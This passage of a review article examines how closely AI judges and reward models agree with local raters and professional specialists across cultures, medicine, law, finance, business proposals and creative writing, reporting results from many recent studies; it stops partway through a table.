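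Documented norms are incomplete, so an AI judge that relies on them can miss cultural errors. *JuICE* includes 98 responses that an AI judge found consistent with a documented norm, and these still contained an average of 6.1 errors each. One described black garlic in chocolate truffles and ice cream as a feature of modern Korean bakeries. The judge accepted it because Korean garlic bread is often sweet, but Korean annotators did not recognise any such dessert.

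### Scores from five African communities

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one AI judge can serve several communities. Language models wrote 199 illustrated stories about managing diabetes in everyday life in five communities. The stories were in Portuguese for the Xichangana community in Mozambique and in English for the other four. Nineteen people rated from 0 to 100 how well the stories about their own community fitted it. Five AI judges used the same scale.

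| Community | Correlation between AI judges and local raters | Agreement among local raters (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.82–0.89 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.67–0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.50–0.64 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.39–0.51 | 0.33 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.26–0.40 | 0.60–0.63 |

The local raters again objected to both plain errors and subtler ones. An AmaXhosa story presented *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, as a food. *Sadza*, a Zimbabwean dish, appeared in stories about three communities outside Zimbabwe. A Xichangana rater explained that nobody wears a hat to a hospital appointment, because it is disrespectful, and another noticed that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian. Some stories contained no mistakes but could have been set anywhere.

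None of the AmaXhosa correlations was statistically significant, but the judges' scores may still have been related to people's. With about 40 stories per community and a strict cut-off to account for 25 tests, a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.47 to be significant. AmaXhosa raters agreed with one another about as well as Luo raters did, so noisy human ratings do not explain why the judges did so much worse on the AmaXhosa stories.

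The Xichangana result is harder to interpret because the raters gave nearly every story a low score, averaging 24.5. With so little variation, even a good judge would struggle to reproduce their ranking. The AI judges scored these stories 35 to 45 points higher than the raters did.

As with offensiveness ratings, an error of the same size for every story would not change any preference label, but it could change which responses a developer keeps when keeping only those that score above 60. For AmaXhosa stories, the weak correlation suggests that the ranking is unreliable, which would affect preference labels.

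### Reluctance to give low scores

An AI judge that avoids low scores can seem to share one culture's taste. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called VOIR DIRE, with 626 AI-generated images of food, fashion and architecture. Half show American versions of things and half show similar things from mainland China. Five US and five Chinese raters answered a question about each image on a five-point scale. A picture of a convenience-store meal, for example, might suggest poor quality to an American and a fresh, reliable meal to someone from China.

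Raters from the same country mostly agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for the US group and 0.74 for the Chinese group), but the two groups' average ratings were almost uncorrelated (−0.12). Both groups correctly recognised which culture each image came from, so they disagreed about value rather than about what the images showed. All ten raters knew both cultures well, which probably made the gap smaller than it would be among people who know only one.

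Six AI judges, three from US companies and three from Chinese ones, rated the same images. Their average distance from each group was:

| Images | Distance from US raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

Much of the difference arises because the judges rarely gave low scores. Only 6–16% of each judge's ratings were 1 or 2. Even on the 213 images that US raters scored 2 or less on average, the judges gave a 1 or 2 only 10–24% of the time. If US raters give a meal 2 and Chinese raters give it 4, a judge that scores almost everything 3 or above will usually miss the US rating, however much it has learned about either cuisine.

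The judges, including those from US companies, came closer to the Chinese raters, which suggests that AI judges don't always default to Western values. Where a judge was developed changed the gap by only about 0.1 points. In opinion surveys, by contrast, models' answers came closest to those of people in the US and similar countries, and the models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested mostly wrote secular, individualist replies.

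Lee and colleagues warn that the choice of images determined which group the judges seemed closer to. The researchers deliberately included many images that divided the two groups, and the Chinese raters scored most of these higher. If the images had been ones that Americans liked and Chinese raters disliked, the judges' avoidance of low scores would have made them seem closer to the Americans instead.

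Preference labels depend more on how responses rank than on how high they score. On average, the US raters scored American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, the Chinese raters scored them 0.85 points lower, and the AI judges scored them 0.16 points higher. The judges might therefore lean slightly toward the American version when choosing between American and Chinese versions of the same thing, even though their scores are closer to the Chinese raters'. Across the full set of images, however, all six judges' ratings correlated better with the Chinese group's. A lean in scores doesn't show which response a judge would choose.

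AI judges sometimes give lower scores than local raters. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with native speakers as raters of tutoring answers in ten African languages, and the native speakers gave higher scores on most criteria. In the African story study, two judges scored Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points lower than local raters did. A developer cannot correct for leniency by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because judges score higher than local raters for some communities and tasks and lower for others.

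### Why personas and examples left the lean in place

Lee and colleagues told the judges to answer as an American or a Chinese person. They scored each rating on a scale from −1, the Chinese raters' average, to +1, the US raters' average. If Chinese raters give an image 4 and US raters give it 2, a rating of 3.35 scores −0.35. The judges' average score on Chinese images was also −0.35 before the researchers added examples. With an American persona, it moved to −0.20, still closer to the Chinese raters' average. Only one of the six judges, Llama 4 Scout, crossed the midpoint.

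The prompt changed the ratings without making them accurate, as with the demographic personas described earlier. When US raters scored an image 2 or less, even the strongest American persona produced a score that low only 22–27% of the time.

The researchers then showed the judges five rated images before each test image, one for each score from 1 to 5. The share of 1s and 2s on Chinese images stayed at 11–13%, even though the examples should have taught the judges to use the bottom of the scale. The share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 points, and the average moved further toward the Chinese raters, to between −0.40 and −0.44. Whether the example scores came from US or Chinese raters made almost no difference, which suggests that the judges weren't learning a group's taste from them, though five examples are very few to learn it from.

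Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges have a cultural bias as well as giving too few low scores, because part of the tilt remains when the judges are given an American persona. But the personas only partly restored low scores, so the shortage of low scores could explain some of the remaining tilt. The judges' higher correlation with Chinese raters is more direct evidence of a separate cultural bias, since raising every score by the same amount would not change the correlation. That evidence is still incomplete, because a judge that compresses low scores into a narrower range can also change the correlation.

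Their recommendation to report a judge's fit with each group of raters separately holds under either explanation, because an average across all ten would hide the split.

### Safety labels and consistency across languages

AI judges agree more closely with local raters when the question has a shared definition. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages, on subjects such as caste, religion and health. GPT-4o labelled each response safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous, and 18 bilingual annotators labelled a sample of 3,000.

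Agreement between GPT-4o and the annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. Agreement among the annotators was 0.67, which GPT-4o roughly matched in the languages where it scored highest. By subject, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators most on harmful instructions (0.71), less on prompts about gender and caste (0.61), and least on deliberately tricky prompts (0.56).

The annotators used almost the same written definitions as GPT-4o, which makes agreement easier. Their instructions also allowed them to use Google Translate, so some human labels may reflect a translation more than a native reading. In a separate check of 400 responses, the researchers found 33 unsafe responses labelled safe, including some that promoted caste stereotypes, and 15 harmless ones labelled unsafe.

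AI judges agree closely with people in most languages when the question is even simpler. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), three AI judges decided whether a model had complied with a request for misinformation or refused it. They typically agreed with people more than 85% of the time, but noticeably less often in Igbo. Neither study tested judges on which of two acceptable responses suits a culture better.

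*IndicSafe* also reports that only 12.8% of prompts received the same safety label in every language. The models wrote a new response in each language, and some responses really were less safe than others, so this figure does not measure the judge's consistency.

Testing the judge itself requires holding the response constant. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* by translating one set of questions and answers from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six judges answered yes or no on six criteria, including whether the response took account of cultural cues in the question.

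Cultural sensitivity was the least consistent criterion. On questions seeking advice, Llama 3.3's labels matched across languages 96% of the time, but its alpha was 0.09 because it gave nearly every response the same label. GPT-4o mini gave every response the same label, so its labels matched 100% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception, with 96% matching labels and an alpha of 0.75.

For comparison, alphas for whether a response explained its decision ranged from 0.63 to 0.97 on the same questions. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which language produced the better verdicts. Machine translation may also have weakened some cultural cues. But a judge whose verdicts on cultural sensitivity change with the language must be wrong in at least one language, unless the translation changed the response itself.

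Researchers often don't check for these differences. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI judges on more than English text and found that 23 had compared their judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, sometimes only English even though the judge worked in several. Eight papers made no such comparison, and three of those used AI judges on languages with little training data. The review also cites work by Hada and colleagues in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when people disagreed, especially in languages with little training data and in non-Latin scripts.

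### Reward models and Think-as-Locals

Reward models can have the same weaknesses as AI judges. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* introduced CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures. For each prompt, a reward model or AI judge must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 76.5%. Models did best on safety and worst on values, where their results also varied most between cultures.

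To find out what affects the scores, the researchers edited responses about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. If a response explains what a family eats at a festival, for example, naming the wrong dish should change its score a lot, while rewording the sentence should change it very little. The best reward models' scores followed this pattern. Weaker models' scores changed more when the researchers reworded the response, translated it or removed the name of the culture than when they changed the cultural content. Training a chatbot with such a model could teach it to name a country without teaching it anything about that country.

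The researchers' remedy, Think-as-Locals, has an AI judge write down criteria for a good answer in that culture before it chooses. Reinforcement learning then rewards the judge in two ways. It receives +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. It also receives a bonus based on how much its written reasoning raised the probability of the correct verdict:

bonus = ln(probability with reasoning) − ln(probability without reasoning)

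If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct verdict from 50% to 80%, the bonus is ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. This formula applies to verdicts one token long. For longer verdicts, the researchers average over the tokens.

On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, Think-as-Locals raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 62.6% to 78.8%, above the 76.0% of the much larger Qwen3-235B. Most of that gain may come from the training data, because another reasoning method trained on comparable data from the same kind of model reached 75.5%. The remaining three points or so may come from features specific to Think-as-Locals.

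Language models built part of CARB's answer key, which also limits what these scores mean. GPT-4o turned reference material into questions and translated prompts. Leading models wrote the correct responses from notes on the right culture, and a pool of 24 models wrote the wrong ones from notes that did not match the question. People refined the prompts and checked 200 sets of responses per culture, with over 80% agreement. A high score therefore shows mainly that a model can tell which response matches the reference notes. The jasmine story in *JuICE* would be a harder test because it was about the right country but got the meaning wrong.

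CARB's prompts about values come from the World Values Survey, in which people in the same country give different answers, but its answer key accepts only one response as correct. Think-as-Locals trains the judge toward that response. This may help a judge that doesn't know a local custom, but where local people disagree, the training rewards the judge for taking one side.

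## AI judges compared with specialists where professional knowledge decides

Professional training lets readers notice errors that most people miss. An AI judge that also misses those errors can agree well with ordinary users and still disagree with dietitians or lawyers. An early study found this pattern in two health professions. Results since 2025 are more varied, and AI judges tend to do better when specialists have written down what to check.

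### Dietitians, psychologists and lay users

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare responses from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to 25 requests in their own field. The specialists chose the better response overall and then answered two narrower questions, such as which response was more accurate. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The researchers later asked ten lay users per field for their overall choices.

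| Agreement on the better response | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with each other | 75% | 72% |
| AI judge with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| AI judge with specialists, professional persona | 68% | 64% |
| AI judge with lay users | 80% | 80% |
| AI judge with lay users, professional persona | 76% | 76% |

The professional persona was an instruction to GPT-4 to answer as an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist. It moved the labels closer to the specialists' and further from lay users', but by only four percentage points each time. The AI judge's figures are all multiples of 4%, which is consistent with counting each of the 25 requests once, so each change probably comes from a single request.

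On the same count, GPT-4 matched lay users on more requests than it matched specialists, by four in dietetics and five in mental health. The researchers report a significant difference (p < 0.0001). With gaps this small, a test can produce such a low p-value only by treating many people's answers to the same 25 requests as separate evidence, so the result is weak evidence that the gap would appear with other requests.

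GPT-4's agreement with specialists on the narrower questions was uneven. The first figure in each cell is without the persona and the second is with it:

| Question | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56%, 67% | 80%, 80% |
| Clarity | 55%, 60% | 70%, 40% |
| Professional standards | 80%, 80% | 64%, 73% |
| Educational context | 55%, 45% | 60%, 70% |
| Personalisation | 56%, 44% | 67%, 67% |

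There were only about ten requests behind each figure, so the fall from 70% to 40% on clarity comes from about three.

GPT-4 often missed the kinds of problems that specialists described in their written explanations. One dietitian objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates, and another said a response should have warned a person with diabetes about the ketogenic diet. A psychologist called a response harmful because it used a few nonspecific symptoms to tell the user what condition they probably had. GPT-4's own explanations tended to repeat details from the responses and praise their thoroughness.

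GPT-4 and the specialists also used different standards for clarity. GPT-4 usually treated the more detailed response as the clearer one. Specialists wanted plain language that a client could understand, and one psychologist preferred a short answer because more information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Both favoured responses that told people to see a professional. But GPT-4 wrote its explanations after choosing, so they may not show why it chose as it did.

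### Newer judges and open comparisons

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested a grader based on GPT-5 across a much wider range of work. The OpenAI benchmark covers 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and financial analysts but no research scientists. Three professionals from the relevant occupation compared each piece of AI work with a human professional's, taking over an hour per comparison on average. The automated grader made the same comparisons on 208 public tasks, after the researchers removed 12 that it could not grade reliably.

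A verdict counts as 1 if it favours the AI's work, 0 if it favours the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For a human verdict H and an automated verdict A,

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

so calling a tie where a professional picked a winner earns half credit. The grader agreed with professionals 65.7% of the time, and professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. A grader that tossed a coin would average 50%, so this one achieved about three-quarters of the professionals' lead over chance. It did less well on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output.

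Physicians' preferences were harder to reproduce. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) matched 149 US physicians to questions in their own specialties from doctors who use OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. Across 620 questions, the physicians made 1,156 comparisons between answers by OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. They rated accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of verification and completeness. Two physicians who saw the same pair agreed 74–77% of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.09 on ease of verification and 0.23–0.38 on the other four qualities.

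The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs. They generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but ranked the other systems differently. Comparing four systems two at a time on five qualities gives 30 orderings. The reported rank correlations imply that Gemini matched the physicians on 22 of these, Claude on 19 and GPT-5.5 on 12. The three judges combined matched 14, while random guessing would match 15 on average. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which the physicians ranked last on every quality.

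These rankings exaggerate some of the disagreement. The physicians' accuracy scores for Claude and Gemini were less than one point apart on a scale from −100 to 100, so an AI judge that ranked the two in the opposite order would hardly disagree with the physicians. OpenEvidence also ran the surveys, and about half the physicians had accounts with it. Those without accounts preferred OpenEvidence too, but by a smaller margin.

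The physicians tended to rate longer answers to other doctors' questions as more accurate and complete, but Szymanski's dietitians and psychologists, who were judging advice for clients, often wanted short answers. If a prompt tells an AI judge only to act as a medical professional, it may not indicate which reader the response is for.

AI judges agree more with specialists on pairs where the specialists agree with one another. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 4 as a judge on 576 pairs of responses to difficult patient cases. At least two clinicians had compared each pair, and all had agreed on the better response. The judge's kappa with them was 0.58, or 0.72 without ties. When the question was which response was safer, the judge's kappa fell to 0.31, the same as the clinicians' kappa with one another.

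Safety often involves a trade-off. If a user describes a mild headache, advising them to go to an emergency department reduces the chance of missing a rare emergency, while explaining how to treat it at home and when to seek help avoids an unnecessary visit. Clinicians who know the same facts can still weigh these risks differently.

### Why AI judges miss professional errors

Some errors are visible only to a reader who knows what a term means in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes AI judges that confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred diagnoses when checking medical codes, which made the model being tested look better than it was. In another study the review cites, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with human annotators when checking medical concepts fell from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.24 after the researchers altered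 the concepts. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had two AI judges check medical training data, and the judges found only three of six factual errors and one of four fabrications.

An omission is harder to notice because nothing in the response is false. Suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen to take without mentioning that they take a blood thinner. A response with a clear dosing schedule looks complete, but a clinician might reject it for not asking about other medicines.

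*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had two independent clinicians and four AI judges decide whether 50 such answers were appropriate. GPT-5.5 approved 17 answers that the stricter clinician rejected. Requiring all four judges to approve an answer reduced this to eight or nine and raised kappa from 0.26 to 0.56. Grok did about as well on its own (0.55), so the gain came from stricter judging rather than from combining judges. The sample is small, and the confidence intervals for all these figures are wide.

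Li and colleagues report that AI judges sometimes reward fluent text despite factual errors, mistake good organisation for completeness, and treat an assertive tone as a sign of expertise. Human readers without medical training may make the same mistakes, which could help explain why GPT-4 agreed with lay users more often than with specialists.

### Turning a preference into specific checks

Scoring criteria written by specialists give an AI judge some of the knowledge it lacks. A developer asks the judge whether each response meets conditions that a specialist has chosen and weighted, rather than which response is better. The judge then does not have to work out what a good answer should contain.

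HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this method to 5,000 health conversations. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for it, with positive points for desirable content and negative points for errors. Each response is scored as follows:

score = sum of points for the criteria met / total positive points available

Suppose a user reports chest pain. A response earns 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and loses 6 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. A response that advises calling an ambulance and recommends a drug, but asks no questions, scores 10 − 6 = 4 out of a possible 15 points, or 27%. Comparing the scores of two responses gives a preference label.

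*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether responses met 34 of the benchmark's criteria. OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44, even though physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time.

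GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another, but that is a modest standard. The physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of verdicts were "met", they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance, so their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was a little under 0.4. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer test cases might therefore raise agreement, although missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

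Lawyers and finance professionals have run similar comparisons. In *SoK*, Nagl (2026) reviews AI grading of legal answers, including a US test of legal research and a Chinese test of practical legal tasks. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three AI judges with three financial analysts on 4,052 checks of research reports.

| Task | Specialists | AI judge with specialists | Specialists with each other |
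|---|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 186 physicians | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| US legal research | Three attorneys per item | kappa 0.71–0.73 | kappa 0.64 |
| Chinese legal practice | At least three legal experts | correlation 0.72–0.86 | correlation 0.84–0.88 |
| Financial reports | Three analysts | 85%, kappa 0.69 | 81%, kappa 0.62 |

*LexRubric* (2026), another Chinese legal benchmark, reports 79% agreement (a kappa of 0.59) between its AI judge and three legal experts. Nagl notes that the paper doesn't report how much the experts agreed with each other, so it is unclear how much the judge could improve.

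### Individual specialists and their majority

Nagl points out that the US legal study compared the AI judges with the majority verdict of three attorneys but compared individual attorneys with each other. The result therefore does not show that the AI judges were better than attorneys.

A judge that always sides with the majority already outscores individuals, and this comparison widens its lead. If 80% of attorneys would say that an answer meets a criterion, such a judge agrees with one attorney 80% of the time, compared with 68% for two attorneys. It agrees with the majority of three attorneys at a rate of

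0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90%, so its lead grows from 12 to 22 points. In the financial study, the researchers compared judges with individual analysts, which avoids part of this problem.

A more lenient standard can raise agreement. Li and colleagues cite a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. In the 13 studies in their review that reported percentage agreement with experts, agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Many of these studies used different tasks and standards, so the median is not an estimate of how a judge would do in a new field.

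AI judges that side with the majority can also hide a reasonable minority view among specialists. Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 AI judges score 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. The examiners and AI judges gave similar scores where the official grading rules settled the matter. On the five answers where the rules gave no guidance, one examiner's reading differed from that of the other two, and no AI judge reproduced that examiner's scores.

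### How much the criteria help

The value of criteria is clearer when the same judge is tested with and without them. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), specialist criteria raised an AI judge's correlation with finance experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.63, while the scores of human graders using the same criteria correlated at 0.99 with one another. Someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt used without criteria, so general instructions from a specialist might have produced part of the gain.

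Nagl describes a similar test on German law exams. Giving GPT-5 a marking scheme and a model answer raised its weighted kappa with human graders from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, which matched the agreement between the human graders. In criminal law, its kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.60. The public law result comes from 16 exam scripts, and the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

An AI judge's scores also depend on who writes the criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a test in which replacing AI-written criteria with expert ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%. It also reports that a model inflates scores when it uses criteria it wrote itself. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), automatically generated criteria reproduced 41–81% of experts' financial criteria and expected values, depending on the benchmark.

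Specialists can save time by editing AI drafts. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. A model proposed changes, and physicians reviewed them. The physicians accepted the model's version of 81% of the criteria and rewrote only 4% from scratch. Editing may have made them less likely to think of criteria the model had missed, though two further physicians checked each case. Specialists were still needed to change the structure of the criteria and their point values.

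*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying criteria without using human labels made AI judges agree more with one another, but not more with humans. The judges can converge on an interpretation that specialists did not intend.

### What a list of criteria leaves out

A list of criteria can miss an error serious enough to outweigh everything else. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an AI judge, given the official criteria and correct legal analysis for a professional exam, gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores of 8 to 37. Automatic failure for such errors might have helped, but the researchers did not test it, and examiners disagree about which errors deserve it.

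Criteria can also penalise a valid answer for unexpected reasoning. A lawyer who reasonably concludes that a contract was never formed doesn't need to discuss whether someone broke it, but criteria written for the opposite conclusion would still deduct points for the omission. In one German study that Nagl reviews, the AI judge and human graders disagreed most over presentation and alternative lines of reasoning.

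Using grading criteria in a different country causes similar mistakes. HealthBench's criteria can name foreign emergency numbers, and in one case about cough syrup, a criterion with only the drug's name changed would have penalised a correct statement about the Japanese product's ingredients. Hisada and colleagues found that replacing translated criteria with ones adapted for Japan changed 17.7% of verdicts on the revised criteria, while regrading the same responses without any change altered 7.3%. The ranking of 18 models stayed similar, so verdicts on individual responses can be wrong even when the leaderboard is stable.

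Specialists may judge which response is better more accurately by comparing responses directly than by scoring each against a list of criteria. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys judged AI responses to 30 legal tasks, written at three intended levels of quality. Their direct comparisons closely matched the intended order (a correlation of 0.91), while their criteria scores barely matched it (0.15). GPT-5.4 also agreed more with the attorneys' order when it compared responses directly, but the agreement was still weak (0.38, against 0.20 with criteria).

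The test favoured direct comparison because the researchers had prompted the model to make responses better or worse in every respect. Real responses often have different strengths, and criteria can help a judge weigh them. Direct comparison is enough for a preference label, which only ranks the responses, but a developer who wants to know why a response lost, or whether it is safe enough to use, needs the separate checks.

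### Specialists, laypeople and AI judges

Some AI judges agree with specialists more closely than other people do. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of AI judges and a second human panel were both compared with expert panels. On clinical reasoning, the correlation with the experts was 0.66 for the AI panel and 0.44 for the second human panel. On safety, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50. The second human panel scored only 30 cases, compared with 300 for the AI panel, so its figures are less certain. Borgohain and Mariathas cite another medical test in which reliability was 0.47 between a panel of AI judges and clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves.

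Other evidence is less favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study of real patient cases in which ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators, and another in which the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. Many developers would not detect such differences. Of the 49 studies covered in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 used no human experts to check the judge and 21 used one to four.

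AI judges can also agree with specialists more closely than the lay annotators they replace do. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared ratings of how much emotional support soothed users, helped them see the situation differently, and endorsed what they said. AI judges agreed with the average of two clinically trained raters at kappas of 0.63 to 0.72, while the average lay rating agreed at 0.41 to 0.53. The two trained raters agreed well on soothing (0.80) but much less on endorsement (0.40).

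This does not contradict Szymanski and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 agreed with lay users more than with specialists. They did not report how often the lay users agreed with the specialists. If each request counted once, GPT-4 differed from the lay users on five dietetics requests and from the dietitians on nine. The lay users and dietitians could therefore have agreed on 44% to 84% of requests, depending on how much those two sets overlapped. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians on 64%, so lay labels might have been a better or worse substitute for a dietitian's than GPT-4's were.

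## AI judges compared with specialists where taste or professional judgment decides

Competent specialists often disagree about which of two short stories is better or which business idea deserves funding, and no fact can settle the question the way a wrong drug dose can settle which of two medical answers is better. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) defines a field as creative when experts such as editors and juries, rather than criteria fixed in advance, determine what a product is worth. By this definition, even mathematics and programming are creative, because people decide which papers win prizes and which code to merge. Some standards in these fields may be tacit, meaning that specialists apply them but can't state them. An AI judge that learns a specialist's standards only from written instructions would miss the tacit ones.

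### Nine specialists scoring business proposals

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model could reproduce individual specialists' scores. Three language-technology researchers and six IT professionals had scored six dimensions of AI-written business proposals, each based on a patent. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, much smaller than the leading AI judges. With no information about the specialist, it matched their scores exactly between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the specialist.

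Exact matching is a strict test because a score that is one point off counts as a miss. When the specialists rescored some proposals about three months later, they repeated only 37.5% of their own scores, which is close to the model's 34% exact-match rate with one specialist. However, the specialists' second scores were never more than one point from their first, while 54% of the model's scores were at least two points from that specialist's. The model's large errors are therefore better evidence that it judges differently from the specialists than its low rate of exact matches. The sample of repeated scores may have been tiny, since the reported percentages are all multiples of one-eighth.

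The researchers then adapted the model to each specialist. One method was model editing, which changes selected weights inside a model and was developed mainly for correcting facts. Accuracy rose much more on some dimensions than on others:

| Dimension | Exact matches before editing | Best average after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical validity | 18% | 45% |
| Market size | 20% | 41% |
| Specificity | 30% | 38% |
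| Competitive advantage | 12% | 13% |
| Need validity | 4% | 9% |
| Innovativeness | 1% | 7% |

Lin and colleagues suggest that the model does better where the proposal's text contains the evidence and worse where a specialist draws on outside knowledge or values. Market size fits this explanation poorly. They list it among the dimensions that often require outside knowledge, yet it was one of the easiest for the model to match.

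The lowest figures probably mean that the model consistently scored proposals higher or lower than the specialists did, since random guessing on a ten-point scale would match 10% of the time and the model matched only 1% of the time. A constant difference would not change any preference label, but the study did not test whether the model ranked proposals in the specialists' order.

### Tacit standards or reasons written afterwards

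The specialists also filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each dimension and their reasoning on example proposals. Editing the model with background information alone gave 20–39% exact matches. Adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine specialists, raised it for one and made no difference for one. Adding both the criteria and the reasoning produced the same split. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points with the criteria and 5.1 with both.

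Many of these changes are small. The percentages are consistent with test sets of roughly 40 to 150 scores per specialist. If so, six of the seven drops from adding criteria are one to three scores each. The drops from adding reasoning as well are mostly larger, up to about nine scores. The evidence that written explanations failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

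Lin and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that specialists' judgment is partly tacit. They weigh experience and context in ways they cannot fully describe, so any written account is incomplete. Suppose an investor gives a pitch a low score for competitive advantage because it resembles several that failed, but writes only that she looks for strong patents. A model that follows her written rule would give a high score to a pitch with a strong patent, even if it resembled those failures.

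The rival explanation is that the specialists wrote their reasons after the original scoring. They may have described a sensible rule that did not guide their scores, or their standards may have changed since. Collecting reasons while specialists score would help separate the two explanations. If those reasons improved the model's accuracy and reasons written later did not, the problem would be when the reasons were collected.

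In an Anthropic experiment reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. On each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The experiment shows that specialists' reasons can omit something that affected their decisions. It supports the rival explanation only to that extent, because no such agent influenced the business scores.

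The model and the method may also explain the result. An 8-billion-parameter model may not use a long description well, and a technique developed for facts may not work well for teaching it a scoring style. In *FrontierFinance*, which used a different judge, specialists' criteria greatly improved the judge's agreement with finance experts, though many of those criteria concerned facts and figures.

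Examples worked better than descriptions. Putting a few of a specialist's scored proposals in the prompt raised accuracy for all nine specialists, and fine-tuning on such examples gave 22–46% exact matches. Judging from the percentages, the researchers probably did not use the same test items for every method, so small differences between methods mean little. The advantage of examples fits both explanations, because a specialist's scores reflect tacit standards and do not depend on what the specialist later says about them.

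### Professional writers against AI judges

Studies of creative writing provide more direct evidence about preference labels because the judges choose between two texts. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, combined five datasets into a benchmark of 4,729 judgments of writing quality. Four use labels from people with writing experience, and the fifth, LM Arena, uses labels from the public.

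The researchers also trained their own reward model on 1,000 paragraphs before and after professional editing. The edits came from *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), in which professional writers cut clichés, redundant explanation and awkward phrasing from AI drafts. The table shows how often two AI judges, an AI-text detector called Pangram and the new reward model chose the preferred text:

| Dataset | Texts compared | GPT-4o | o3 | Pangram | Reward model trained on edits |
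|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | AI and human | 7.5% | 67.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
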